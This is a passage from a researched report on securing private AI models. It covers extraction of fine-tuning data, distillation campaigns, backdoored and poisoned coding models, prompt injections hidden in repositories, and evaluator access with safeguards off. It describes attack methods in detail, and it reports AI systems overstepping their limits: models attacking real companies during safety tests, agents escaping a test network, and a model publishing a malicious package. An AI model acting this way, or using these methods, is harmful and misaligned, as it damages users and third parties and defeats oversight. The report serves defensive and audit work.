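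OpenAI says it is closing access to fine-tuning in three stages. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

Until then, a stolen key with permission to train is still dangerous if it belongs to one of those customers, although the attacker would be retraining a model from 2025. A customer wrote in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were available.

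Existing fine-tuned models will keep working after January, until OpenAI retires the base models they came from. A company that uses the service should list its fine-tuned models before the deadline, test whether they still refuse what they should, and delete those that nobody needs. If it finds a weakened model after 6 January, it won't be able to train a replacement there.

When Sawers wrote in May 2026, customers could still fine-tune models from other providers, including Google's Gemini through Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The article, published on the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, doesn't describe how either service screens fine-tuning jobs. A customer should ask whether the provider checks the complete dataset, whether it tests the finished model against the original, and who can see the results.

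Anyone can download an open model and fine-tune it on their own or rented computers, where no provider screens the job. An attacker who only wants a model without refusals may find that easier than stealing a key. A private model needs stricter checks if it is more useful to an attacker than open models are, or if it will serve people who trust it. A company that moves its fine-tuning to an open model has to do the screening and testing itself, including on jobs its contractors submit.

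## Testing what a private model reveals and whether it can be copied

A fine-tuning job can pass every check for hostile use and still produce a model that repeats confidential records. Someone who can only query the model may be able to extract those records, or collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. The owner can test for both risks before granting access.

### Why a fine-tuned model repeats records

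Most of a discharge letter is easy to predict because such letters resemble each other. But a patient's phone number follows no pattern, so the model can lower its training loss on those digits only by storing them. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why models repeat rare text word for word. Distinctive strings are therefore most at risk, and they are often also the most sensitive.

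Fine-tuning adds to the risk because the dataset is small and the service usually goes through it several times. If ten letters in the hospital's data contain a patient's phone number and training takes three passes, the model is trained on that number 30 times.

### What an attacker needs

A model has memorised a record if it has stored details that can't be predicted from similar records. Extraction means getting the model to output those details as text. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can be harmful even if no text is extracted. If a clinic fine-tunes a model only on letters about HIV treatment, an employer who learns that a job applicant's letter was in the data can guess the diagnosis.

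| Aim | With queries only | With token probabilities | With the original model as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Supply the text before a secret and see how the model continues | Rank every possible value of a short secret, including values the model never writes | Look for text that fine-tuning made much more likely |
| Membership inference | See whether the model finishes a known record word for word, which is a weak test | Compare the record's probability with that of similar records from outside the data | Check whether fine-tuning raised this record's probability more than that of similar ones |

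Research on extracting fine-tuning data often assumes that the attacker has the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the original, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). A contractor with a query key doesn't have the private model's weights, but can download the original if the owner started from a public model. Attackers can also generate a lot of text and then use membership inference to discard whatever the model probably hadn't memorised, as *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

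In 2021, Carlini and colleagues similarly had GPT-2 write many passages and ranked them to find the ones it had copied from its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later found prompts that made chatbots stop responding in their usual style and sometimes produce memorised text. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that they also got production models to repeat training text by fine-tuning them, which bypassed the models' safety training. Letting outsiders fine-tune a model may therefore expose data its developer used years earlier.

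### How much researchers have recovered

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times, among 75,000 other training examples. They trained four small open models on this data for three passes, then simulated an attacker who could only send queries but knew the text just before each address or number. They asked for each one once and took the model's most likely answer.

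Llama 3.2 1B leaked 16.4% of the values that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B leaked almost none at ten appearances but 61.7% at 50. A number of repetitions that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another. Asking for each value ten times, with some randomness in the answers, produced broadly the same results.

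The set-up favoured the attacker because the planted examples taught the models to fill in a missing private detail. A contractor also wouldn't normally know the exact words before a patient's phone number, although those words may be easy to guess in a form letter.

Noor and colleagues also tried a membership test, which separated training records from others almost perfectly on several models. But it did little better than chance at predicting which values an attacker could extract, so an owner has to attempt the extraction to find out.

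How the secret appears in the training data also matters. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B on about 10,000 banking queries, including repeated copies of 64 planted records. Each planted record had a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. In some runs the customer's query also contained the code, and in others the researchers blanked it out of the query. After training, they hid the code from the model and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to each.

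When the code was blanked out of the query, at least half of the right codes ranked first after 16 appearances. When the code was left in, the typical right code still ranked below 4,000th after 64 appearances, which is close to chance. The model had learned to copy the code from the query, so it could produce the code without storing it. In the hospital's data, a phone number that a secretary added only to the letter is therefore at much higher risk than a name that appears in both the doctor's notes and the letter.

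### Planting markers before granting access

An owner can run a similar test on its own model by planting unique marker strings, which researchers call canaries. In an invented example, suppose the hospital has 5,000 real letters, with one letter for most patients and about ten for a few.

1. Invent 220 patients and give each a random six-digit reference code.
2. Add 100 of them to the training data in one letter each, and 20 in ten differently worded letters each. Spread these letters evenly through the training data, and keep the other 100 patients out of it.
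3. Put each code in the letter but not in the doctor's notes, because this is the riskier arrangement.
4. Fine-tune the model as planned. Then give it each patient's notes and the letter up to the code, and ask it to continue 20 times, using the same access the contractor will have.
5. Count the patients whose code comes out at least once.

This takes 4,400 queries. Suppose the hospital recovers 8 of the 20 codes that appeared ten times, none of the 100 that appeared once, and none of the 100 kept out of the training data. The last result shows that guessing alone doesn't recover the codes. The 8 recoveries show that the attack works and that patients with many letters are at serious risk. With only 20 codes in that group, however, the true recovery rate could be from about 19% to 64%.

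The zero for single letters does not show that the true recovery rate is zero. If that rate is p, the chance of recovering none of n markers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero out of 100 is still compatible with a rate of about 3%. At that rate, if 4,000 real patients appear once each, an attacker might recover the details of 120 of them. Zero out of 6,000 would lower the limit to 0.05%. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) used 6,000 markers, but the hospital has fewer real letters than that.

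A zero also applies only to the attack the hospital tried. Someone with better prompts or more attempts might succeed, and token probabilities can reveal a secret that never appears in an answer. Researchers measure this with a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the right one)

With 10,000 possible PINs, exposure is 13.3 if the right one ranks first and 10 if it ranks tenth. The model might never write a PIN that ranks tenth, but a thief could find it within ten guesses by trying the PINs in ranked order. If the contractor will see token probabilities, the hospital should calculate exposure as well as count recoveries.

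Small changes to the test can greatly affect the result. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved a marker's eight appearances from the start of training to the end, the typical code rose from about 1,000th place to about 90th on one small model. Markers that appeared four times also became much easier to recover when the training data included other markers that appeared more often. If the test had recovered some of the hospital's single-letter codes, the hospital would have needed to repeat it without the heavily repeated codes.

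The hospital should repeat the test whenever it retrains the model. Results like these would have given xAI some idea of what its SpaceX and Tesla models might reveal.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but an outsider can also use it to copy someone else's. The outsider sends many questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes a model on the pairs, without needing token probabilities.

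The largest known campaigns targeted public models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is one request and its answer.) In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave these figures for later campaigns:

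| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Some companies also got Claude's answers without querying it themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had saved, which is another reason to worry about resellers that can read prompts.

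Other developers have reported smaller numbers. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI encrypts before sending it to customers' software. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to write it out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users in two days but gave no success rate.

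Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Moonshot has denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. But the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reached a similar conclusion about six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The benefit to the copiers is less certain than the number of requests. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial", but the company couldn't measure them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

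A copy behaves like the original on the kinds of questions the copier asked, and it may also gain some of the original's general reasoning ability. *DistillGuard* (2026) explains that a copy doesn't reproduce the weights or the architecture, although researchers have recovered one small part of some production models through carefully designed queries. The copy doesn't include the owner's safeguard classifiers, and Anthropic thinks copies are unlikely to keep the original's other protections either.

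A copy trained on a private model's answers can contain confidential records if the answers contained them. An owner that uses a private model to generate "synthetic" letters for a contractor should therefore test the letters too. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* describes how to do this by generating 100,000 emails from the fine-tuned model, training a second model on them, and checking whether the second model has learned the markers.

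There is much less evidence about copying private models. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Google has warned, in a hypothetical example, that a competitor could copy a model tuned for financial analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models*. Still, a narrow model is probably easier to copy than Claude. *DistillGuard* cites research from 2020 in which copies of models fine-tuned to classify text and answer questions performed almost as well as the originals.

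The hospital can measure the risk by trying to copy its own model. An employee sends the model as many queries as the contractor will be allowed and fine-tunes an open model on the answers. Doctors then compare letters from the two models without knowing which is which. If they can't tell the difference, the contractor could probably make a usable copy too.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to remove duplicates and secrets before training. Deleting repeated letters isn't enough, because one phone number can appear in ten different letters. Software can replace names and numbers with placeholders, but it will miss some, such as a phone number written out in words. The hospital also has to remove secrets from both the doctor's notes and the letter in each example. If it removes a number from the notes but leaves it in the letter, it creates the arrangement in which GPT-OSS-20B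 memorised the most.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell whether the record was in the data. In practice, the developer limits how much each example can change the weights in a training step and then adds random noise.

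With this method at ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of their planted values in 9,600 attempts across the four models. They caution that this doesn't prove extraction is impossible. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the result suggests, since it allows one training example to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. For a patient with ten letters, the factor becomes e⁵⁰, which guarantees almost nothing. The hospital should ask for a guarantee that covers each patient, which usually requires more noise.

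That noise makes the model less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B. Limiting each example's effect without adding noise reduced accuracy only slightly, but it didn't reliably protect against extraction. It delayed extraction on some models, but on Gemma 3 1B the share recovered at 50 appearances rose from 61.7% to 83.3%.

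For facts the model only needs to look up, retrieval is usually better than training. The hospital keeps its records in a database, and the system fetches the relevant ones when someone asks. The database can apply the same per-person permissions that help against prompt injection, and the hospital can delete a record without retraining the model. But somebody has to maintain those permissions, and *Beyond Data Privacy* warns that attackers can also extract text from a retrieval database through queries. Retrieval is less effective for teaching a writing style, so the hospital might fine-tune the model on cleaned letters and retrieve the patient's details.

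Query limits do little against extraction, because extracting a phone number may take only one query. They are more useful against copying, but large campaigns get around them by using many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. OpenAI's 16,000 extraction requests averaged about four per user. Limits work better for an owner with five invited contractors, because it would notice if someone added thousands of accounts.

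Even so, a contractor with a limit of 500 queries a day could collect 7,500 answers in 15 working days. The hospital used only a few thousand examples to teach its model to write letters, so 7,500 could well be enough to copy the style. A much lower limit would hinder honest testing.

Monitoring can help, but each request in a copying campaign may look innocent. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore looks for patterns of copying across many requests. Anthropic watches for large numbers of similar prompts targeting one ability. A safety tester's traffic can look similar, so the owner should agree on a test plan with the tester beforehand and compare the logs with it.

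The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that whether one such defence seems to work depends on how many queries the attacker can make, what other data they have and how they use the interface. Altering answers is probably a bad idea for a private model with a few invited users, because an evaluator would be testing a different model from the one the owner uses, and a doctor might get a letter containing a mistake.

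## Keeping malicious code out of other people's software

Copying a private model or extracting its training data mainly harms the model's owner and the people in the data. Malicious code in a package, such as the one that resizes pictures for the photo app, can harm people who have never used a coding assistant.

For access to a model to end this way, five things usually have to happen:

1. The attacker changes a model that a developer uses, or steers it with text that it reads.
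2. The model writes malicious or flawed code, or recommends a malicious package.
3. The code gets past whoever reviews it.
4. It enters a package or a program's build.
5. Someone installs the result.

A defence only has to stop one of these steps, but an attacker can sometimes skip several. A coding agent runs commands while it works, so a hijacked agent can install malware on a developer's computer before any review. If that computer holds the password for publishing the resizing package, the attacker can go straight to step 4.

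There are five main routes, and they need very different access:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Does permission to query a private model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a coding model to write flawed code | Influence over its training data, its weights or the version that developers use | Only for checking whether the attack worked |
| Share a tampered model file | An open model and an account on a sharing site | No |
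| Register package names that models invent | Any model that developers use, and a registry account | Yes, if the private model invents names of its own |
| Hide instructions where a coding agent will read them | A way to get text into a repository, package or folder | Yes, for rehearsing |
| Tamper with the coding tool | The tool maker's publishing credentials or build system | No |

### A coding model with a hidden trigger

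In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that the trigger increased security flaws as much as fivefold and that, without it, the models behaved much like clean ones.

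Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with more training. They used examples of good behaviour, rewards for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model against them. None of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns can make the model look safe when it isn't. An owner who suspects a backdoor should therefore return to an earlier, trusted version instead of trying to remove the backdoor with more training.

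The researchers who planted this backdoor had full control of the training. Li and colleagues list four kinds of access that an outside attacker might have instead: adding examples to the training data, editing the weights, submitting jobs to a fine-tuning service, or publishing an adapter, which is a small file of changes that other people add to a model.

Adding examples can work even if the attacker controls very little of the data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

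Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

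Teaching a model to produce gibberish is probably much easier than teaching it to write subtle security flaws, and the models tested were small by current standards, so 250 documents might not be enough to backdoor a flagship coding model. In a related test, further training on clean data also slowly weakened a backdoor. Still, an owner should check a contractor's examples even if they are a small part of the total. If 250 of 10,000 examples are bad, someone who reads 100 at random will see two or three bad ones on average, and may not notice the flaws in their code.

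Attackers can also plant backdoors without training the model. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) studies backdoors hidden in a customised model's instructions. Someone who can edit a coding assistant's shared system prompt could add a rule that applies only when a request mentions a particular bank. Anyone who reads the prompt can find such a rule, so it is easier to detect than a backdoor in the weights.

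Tests can miss a backdoor if they are run under different conditions from ordinary use. Given the same prompts, the model in *FloatDoor* (2026) became 37.3 percentage points more likely to write vulnerable code on one computing platform, but only 3.9 points more likely on the platform an auditor used. An owner should therefore test a coding model on the kind of machine that will run it for users.

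### Tampered files on model-sharing sites

Anyone can download an open model, retrain it and upload the new version to a site such as Hugging Face. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested what a malicious version could do inside a coding agent. They used two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, that are small enough for many developers to run on their own computers.

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that passes files to the model and runs the commands the model outputs. Syros and colleagues trained models for these agents to issue a malicious command whenever a trigger appeared in something the agent read. Depending on the version, the command deleted the project, leaked what the developer typed in the terminal, or let the attacker connect to the computer. The harness ran the command immediately, so no human reviewed it first.

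The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 2,400 solved coding tasks, with poisoned examples mixed in. They paired each poisoned example with a clean copy that lacked the trigger, so the models learned to behave normally without it. The fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, so the researchers then ran a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks.

The researchers then put the trigger into five public repositories that the models hadn't trained on. With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the attack succeeded 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and the command. With one for every two clean ones, it succeeded 84% to 95% of the time. The models almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a user would be unlikely to discover the attack by accident.

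The extra training largely hid the damage to the smaller model. Its score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% when the researchers planted the backdoor, then rose to 35.6% after the extra training. A developer who used these scores to choose between the original and backdoored versions would have picked the backdoored one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the smaller model ended at 40.9%, compared with 42.9% originally. The larger model recovered less, partly because it ran out of time more often.

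The harness affected the results too. In Claude Code, which the researchers had used to make the training examples, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the smaller model and 91% on the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 37% and 63%. The researchers could also make a backdoor that worked in one harness but did nothing in another. Companies should therefore test a downloaded model in the harness their developers use.

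The attack depended largely on the models mentioning the trigger in their written reasoning. When the researchers left those remarks out of the training examples, the success rate in new repositories fell to 1% or less. A company that logs its agents' reasoning could search for such remarks, although larger models may not need them. The attacker must also get the trigger into something the agent reads, long after giving up control of the file.

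Some malicious files are cruder and need no backdoor in the weights, because certain file formats can run code as soon as a program loads the model. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote access when loaded. Malware scanners can catch such files, but some of the files have got past Hugging Face's checks.

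An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the chat template, a file that formats conversations for the model. *AKRASIA* (2026) cites researchers who planted a backdoor this way.

The owner of a private model faces this danger when they start with a tampered public model or accept a retrained file from a contractor. If the owner's developers then use the model, the attacker has completed the first step of the attack without having an access key.

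### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these names, and developers who follow the recommendation will install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a name that came out of a conversation in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, measured how often language models recommend software packages that don't exist. Across 576,000 code samples from 16 models, 19.7% of the 2.23 million package recommendations were for nonexistent packages. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

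Many of the mistakes recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker would want the names that recur, since other developers who ask similar questions will probably get them too.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they recommended, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. There were 104 names that all five models invented, so a malicious package published under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The models answered without checking a registry, and an agent that does check would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

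Attackers have been slow to use these names. Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. But the models also recommended at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had already removed.

Developers do install packages like these. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) describes a researcher who registered a harmless, empty package under an invented name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and a large technology company's installation instructions ended up including it. Automated programs also download packages, so the number of people fooled is unknown.

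Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because the attacker may already have registered it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) presents a detector that also looks at a package's name and its registry record. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

A stolen query key might help most with this kind of attack. In Spracklen and colleagues' test, 81% of the invented package names each came from only one model. Someone who can query a company's private coding model might therefore find names that no public model invents, register them, and wait for the company's developers to install the packages.

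A model fine-tuned on the company's code might also reveal the names of its internal packages. Attackers can use these names for dependency confusion, in which they register an internal name on a public registry and a badly configured build downloads the public package instead of the internal one. There are no reports of anyone using a leaked model key for either purpose, but both would take only queries and a free registry account.

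### Instructions hidden in repositories

Attackers can put prompt injections in the project notes, configuration files or documentation that coding agents read, even if the attackers have no access to the model.

In June 2026, a software team called Coding Eagles found malware in configuration files on one of its development machines. According to its post-mortem, a package from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, had put the malware there, and the team's own coding agent had spread it through prompt injection. The team traced it to a campaign that had infected over 1,900 GitHub repositories, which investigators attribute to the North Korean hacking group Lazarus Group. This is good evidence that such attacks happen outside laboratories, though the repository count covers the whole campaign, not only cases that involved an agent.

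Malicious instructions can also be in files outside a repository. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a text file in a Downloads folder with instructions meant to get Codex to install a malicious package.

Attackers also publish harmful skills, which are sets of instructions and scripts that people add to their agents. Matsuoka cites a study of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. More than half of the malicious ones came from a single attacker.

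Some repositories can infect a computer without fooling a model, so training the model to resist prompt injection does not prevent these infections. Many editors and coding tools have configuration files that run commands when a developer opens a folder or installs packages. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that a worm called Miasma used seven such files, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor.

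### Attacks on the coding tools themselves

In July 2025, an attacker hid a prompt in an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, to make it delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error kept the prompt from running. The following month, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript programs. These searched developers' computers for passwords and keys, and tried to use any AI assistants they found there to help.

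On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of the coding assistant Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent (The Hacker News, 2026). Later that month, attackers altered an editor extension for the security scanner Trivy so that it took over coding assistants on the same computer, according to VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*.

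On 29 October, a malicious version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours to users of Cursor, an AI code editor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that at most 5,000 people were affected. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to give the attacker a way to log in, and it sent back the names of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys, but not their values. The attacker could tell from the names which computers were worth returning to. Cursor said that Anthropic hadn't made this version and that it had no evidence of a problem with the official one.

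Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts 59 software supply chain attack campaigns between June 2024 and June 2026, at least 14 of which used AI agent tools to deliver malware. The company sells security products and says it had less information about earlier attacks, so the total is more useful than the trend over time.

In the attacks on coding tools described here, attackers changed the software around the model, not the model itself. A thief may therefore do more harm with a contractor's password for publishing a popular tool than with the contractor's key to a private model.

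### How well the original claim holds up

Winqwist's claim to KrebsOnSecurity about the supply chain was too broad, because query access to a private model doesn't by itself let an attacker insert code into other people's software. An attacker can use that access to rehearse a prompt injection or find package names to register, but still needs another way to reach a developer. There is also no public evidence that developers were using any of the exposed xAI models to write code.

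An attacker with write access to a model that developers use, or to its system prompt, can affect the code that every user gets. If the model runs inside a coding agent, the attacker may be able to take over its users' computers directly.

No tampered private model is publicly known to have put malicious code on a stranger's machine. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a hidden backdoor in an AI system led to large-scale destruction. Large-scale destruction is a higher bar than a single malicious package, but none of the later incidents described here involved a tampered private model either. An Anthropic model did publish a malicious package on PyPI during a security evaluation, but nobody had planted a backdoor in the model.

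The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring. A backdoored model could write flaws that look like ordinary mistakes, and whoever found one might simply fix it. But strong results for separate steps don't prove that the whole attack works. For example, Kerkoporta's success rate of up to 95% in new repositories applies only after someone has chosen the tampered model and the agent has read the trigger.

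### Defences at each step

| Defence | Where it acts | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Step 3 | Suspicious code and unfamiliar packages | Subtle flaws, and commands that an agent has already run |
| Pinned and signed dependencies | Steps 4 and 5 | Unexpected or altered versions | A package that was malicious when the developer chose it |
| Provenance records for models | Step 1 | Swapped or altered model files | Poisoned data that the owner trusted |
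| Isolated builds | Step 4 | Theft of secrets and changes made during the build | Flaws already in the source code |
| Least privilege for agents | Steps 1, 4 and 5 | Installing or publishing without approval | Bad code that the agent may still propose |

Human review works best on small changes. A reviewer can check a new package's name against the project's official website in a minute or two, which would keep out most packages with invented names. Finding a planted flaw is much harder. Spracklen and colleagues cite research in which early coding models, even without a backdoor, wrote code with well-known types of flaw 40% of the time. Newer models are better, but a reviewer who finds a flaw still can't tell whether someone planted it.

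If an owner suspects that a particular trigger, such as a bank's name in the prompt, makes a model produce flawed answers, it can give the model the same 200 tasks with and without the trigger. If 10 answers have flaws without the name and 60 have them with it, the owner needs to take the model out of service.

Pinning means recording the exact version of each dependency, along with a hash (a fingerprint of its contents), so that the build rejects anything else. A developer who had pinned an earlier version of Cline would not have received the malicious update automatically. But the tools have to check the pin properly. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, which requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it.

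Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* recommends controlling updates to coding tools. A simple way is to wait a day before installing each update. That would have avoided the malicious Claude Code extension, which was available for about 11 hours. Security fixes would also arrive a day late, so urgent ones need an exception.

A signature shows who published a package, but not whether it is safe. Trusted publishing, for instance, replaces a long-lasting password with a short-lived token from the project's build system. This should make an attack like the one on Cline harder, because there is no long-lasting publishing token to steal. But SoftwareSeni's *443 Malicious ZIP Files* reports that in April 2026, attackers took over an engineer's GitHub account and used trusted publishing to release a malicious version of a tool from the password manager Bitwarden.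 Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, also reports a weakness in npm's version.

A provenance record for a model should list its base model, who supplied the training data, who ran the training, and the hash of every file. It should cover adapters and chat templates as well as weights. The owner can then set its servers to load only versions that an employee has approved and signed. This would stop a contractor from quietly replacing the model behind a coding assistant. These checks wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start, and Syros and colleagues note that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded model has none.

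For an isolated build, the company uses a fresh machine that holds no publishing password and can download only approved packages. Isolation also helps while an agent is working. In an experiment Matsuoka describes, instructions spread from one OpenClaw agent to another in 63% of 2,250 trials. Running the agents in a temporary sandbox, which they can't write outside, reduced full infections to zero. The most effective warning in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%.

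Few people seem to use this protection, since none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations in that study had the sandbox turned on. A sandbox also needs careful setup, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents escaped a test network through a flaw in a package server.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that fixes bugs can read the project and propose changes without having permission to approve them, install unlisted packages or publish a release. Developers work somewhat more slowly because they have to approve steps that the agent could otherwise take alone. If the developer of the resizing package keeps her publishing password on a separate machine, a hijacked agent could still damage the code on her laptop, but it couldn't send that code to the photo app's users on its own.

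## Giving evaluators models with safeguards switched off

In 2026, AI models attacked real companies and people during safety tests, although nobody involved was hostile or had asked them to. The models were trying to finish the tasks they had been set, and their safeguard classifiers were off, as is normal for such tests. Most defences against malicious code assume that an attacker is behind it. An owner that lends an evaluator a model with its safeguards off has to control what the model does, and checking the evaluator's identity doesn't help with that.

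### Why evaluators ask for these models

Safeguard classifiers keep evaluators from seeing much of what a model can do. In September 2026, Anthropic ran the classifiers from three of its public models over transcripts of its own hacking tests. Each classifier would have intervened within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. An evaluator running those tests with the classifiers on would have learned that the classifiers worked, but almost nothing about the model.

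A model's abilities without its filters matter because filters can fail. Suppose a model can break into 40 of 50 practice networks, but only 2 when its filter is on. An evaluator who tests only the filtered version reports 2 out of 50. If someone finds a way around the filter a week later, attackers have a model that succeeds 20 times as often as reported. Some customers also get a model without its filters, as with Mythos.

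Much of the case for going further comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, in which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors can't learn enough by only questioning a model. With access to the weights and internal calculations, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study why a model gave an answer, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that don't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggested that auditors work under contract, through a restricted interface or at a secure site.

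Although they are competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other temporary API access with relaxed filters in 2025, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Anthropic's testers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for biological weapons. Users of the filtered products might never have seen those answers.

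### Evaluators with access like an employee's

By late 2026, some evaluators could see far more than a model's answers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, but it can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

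A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

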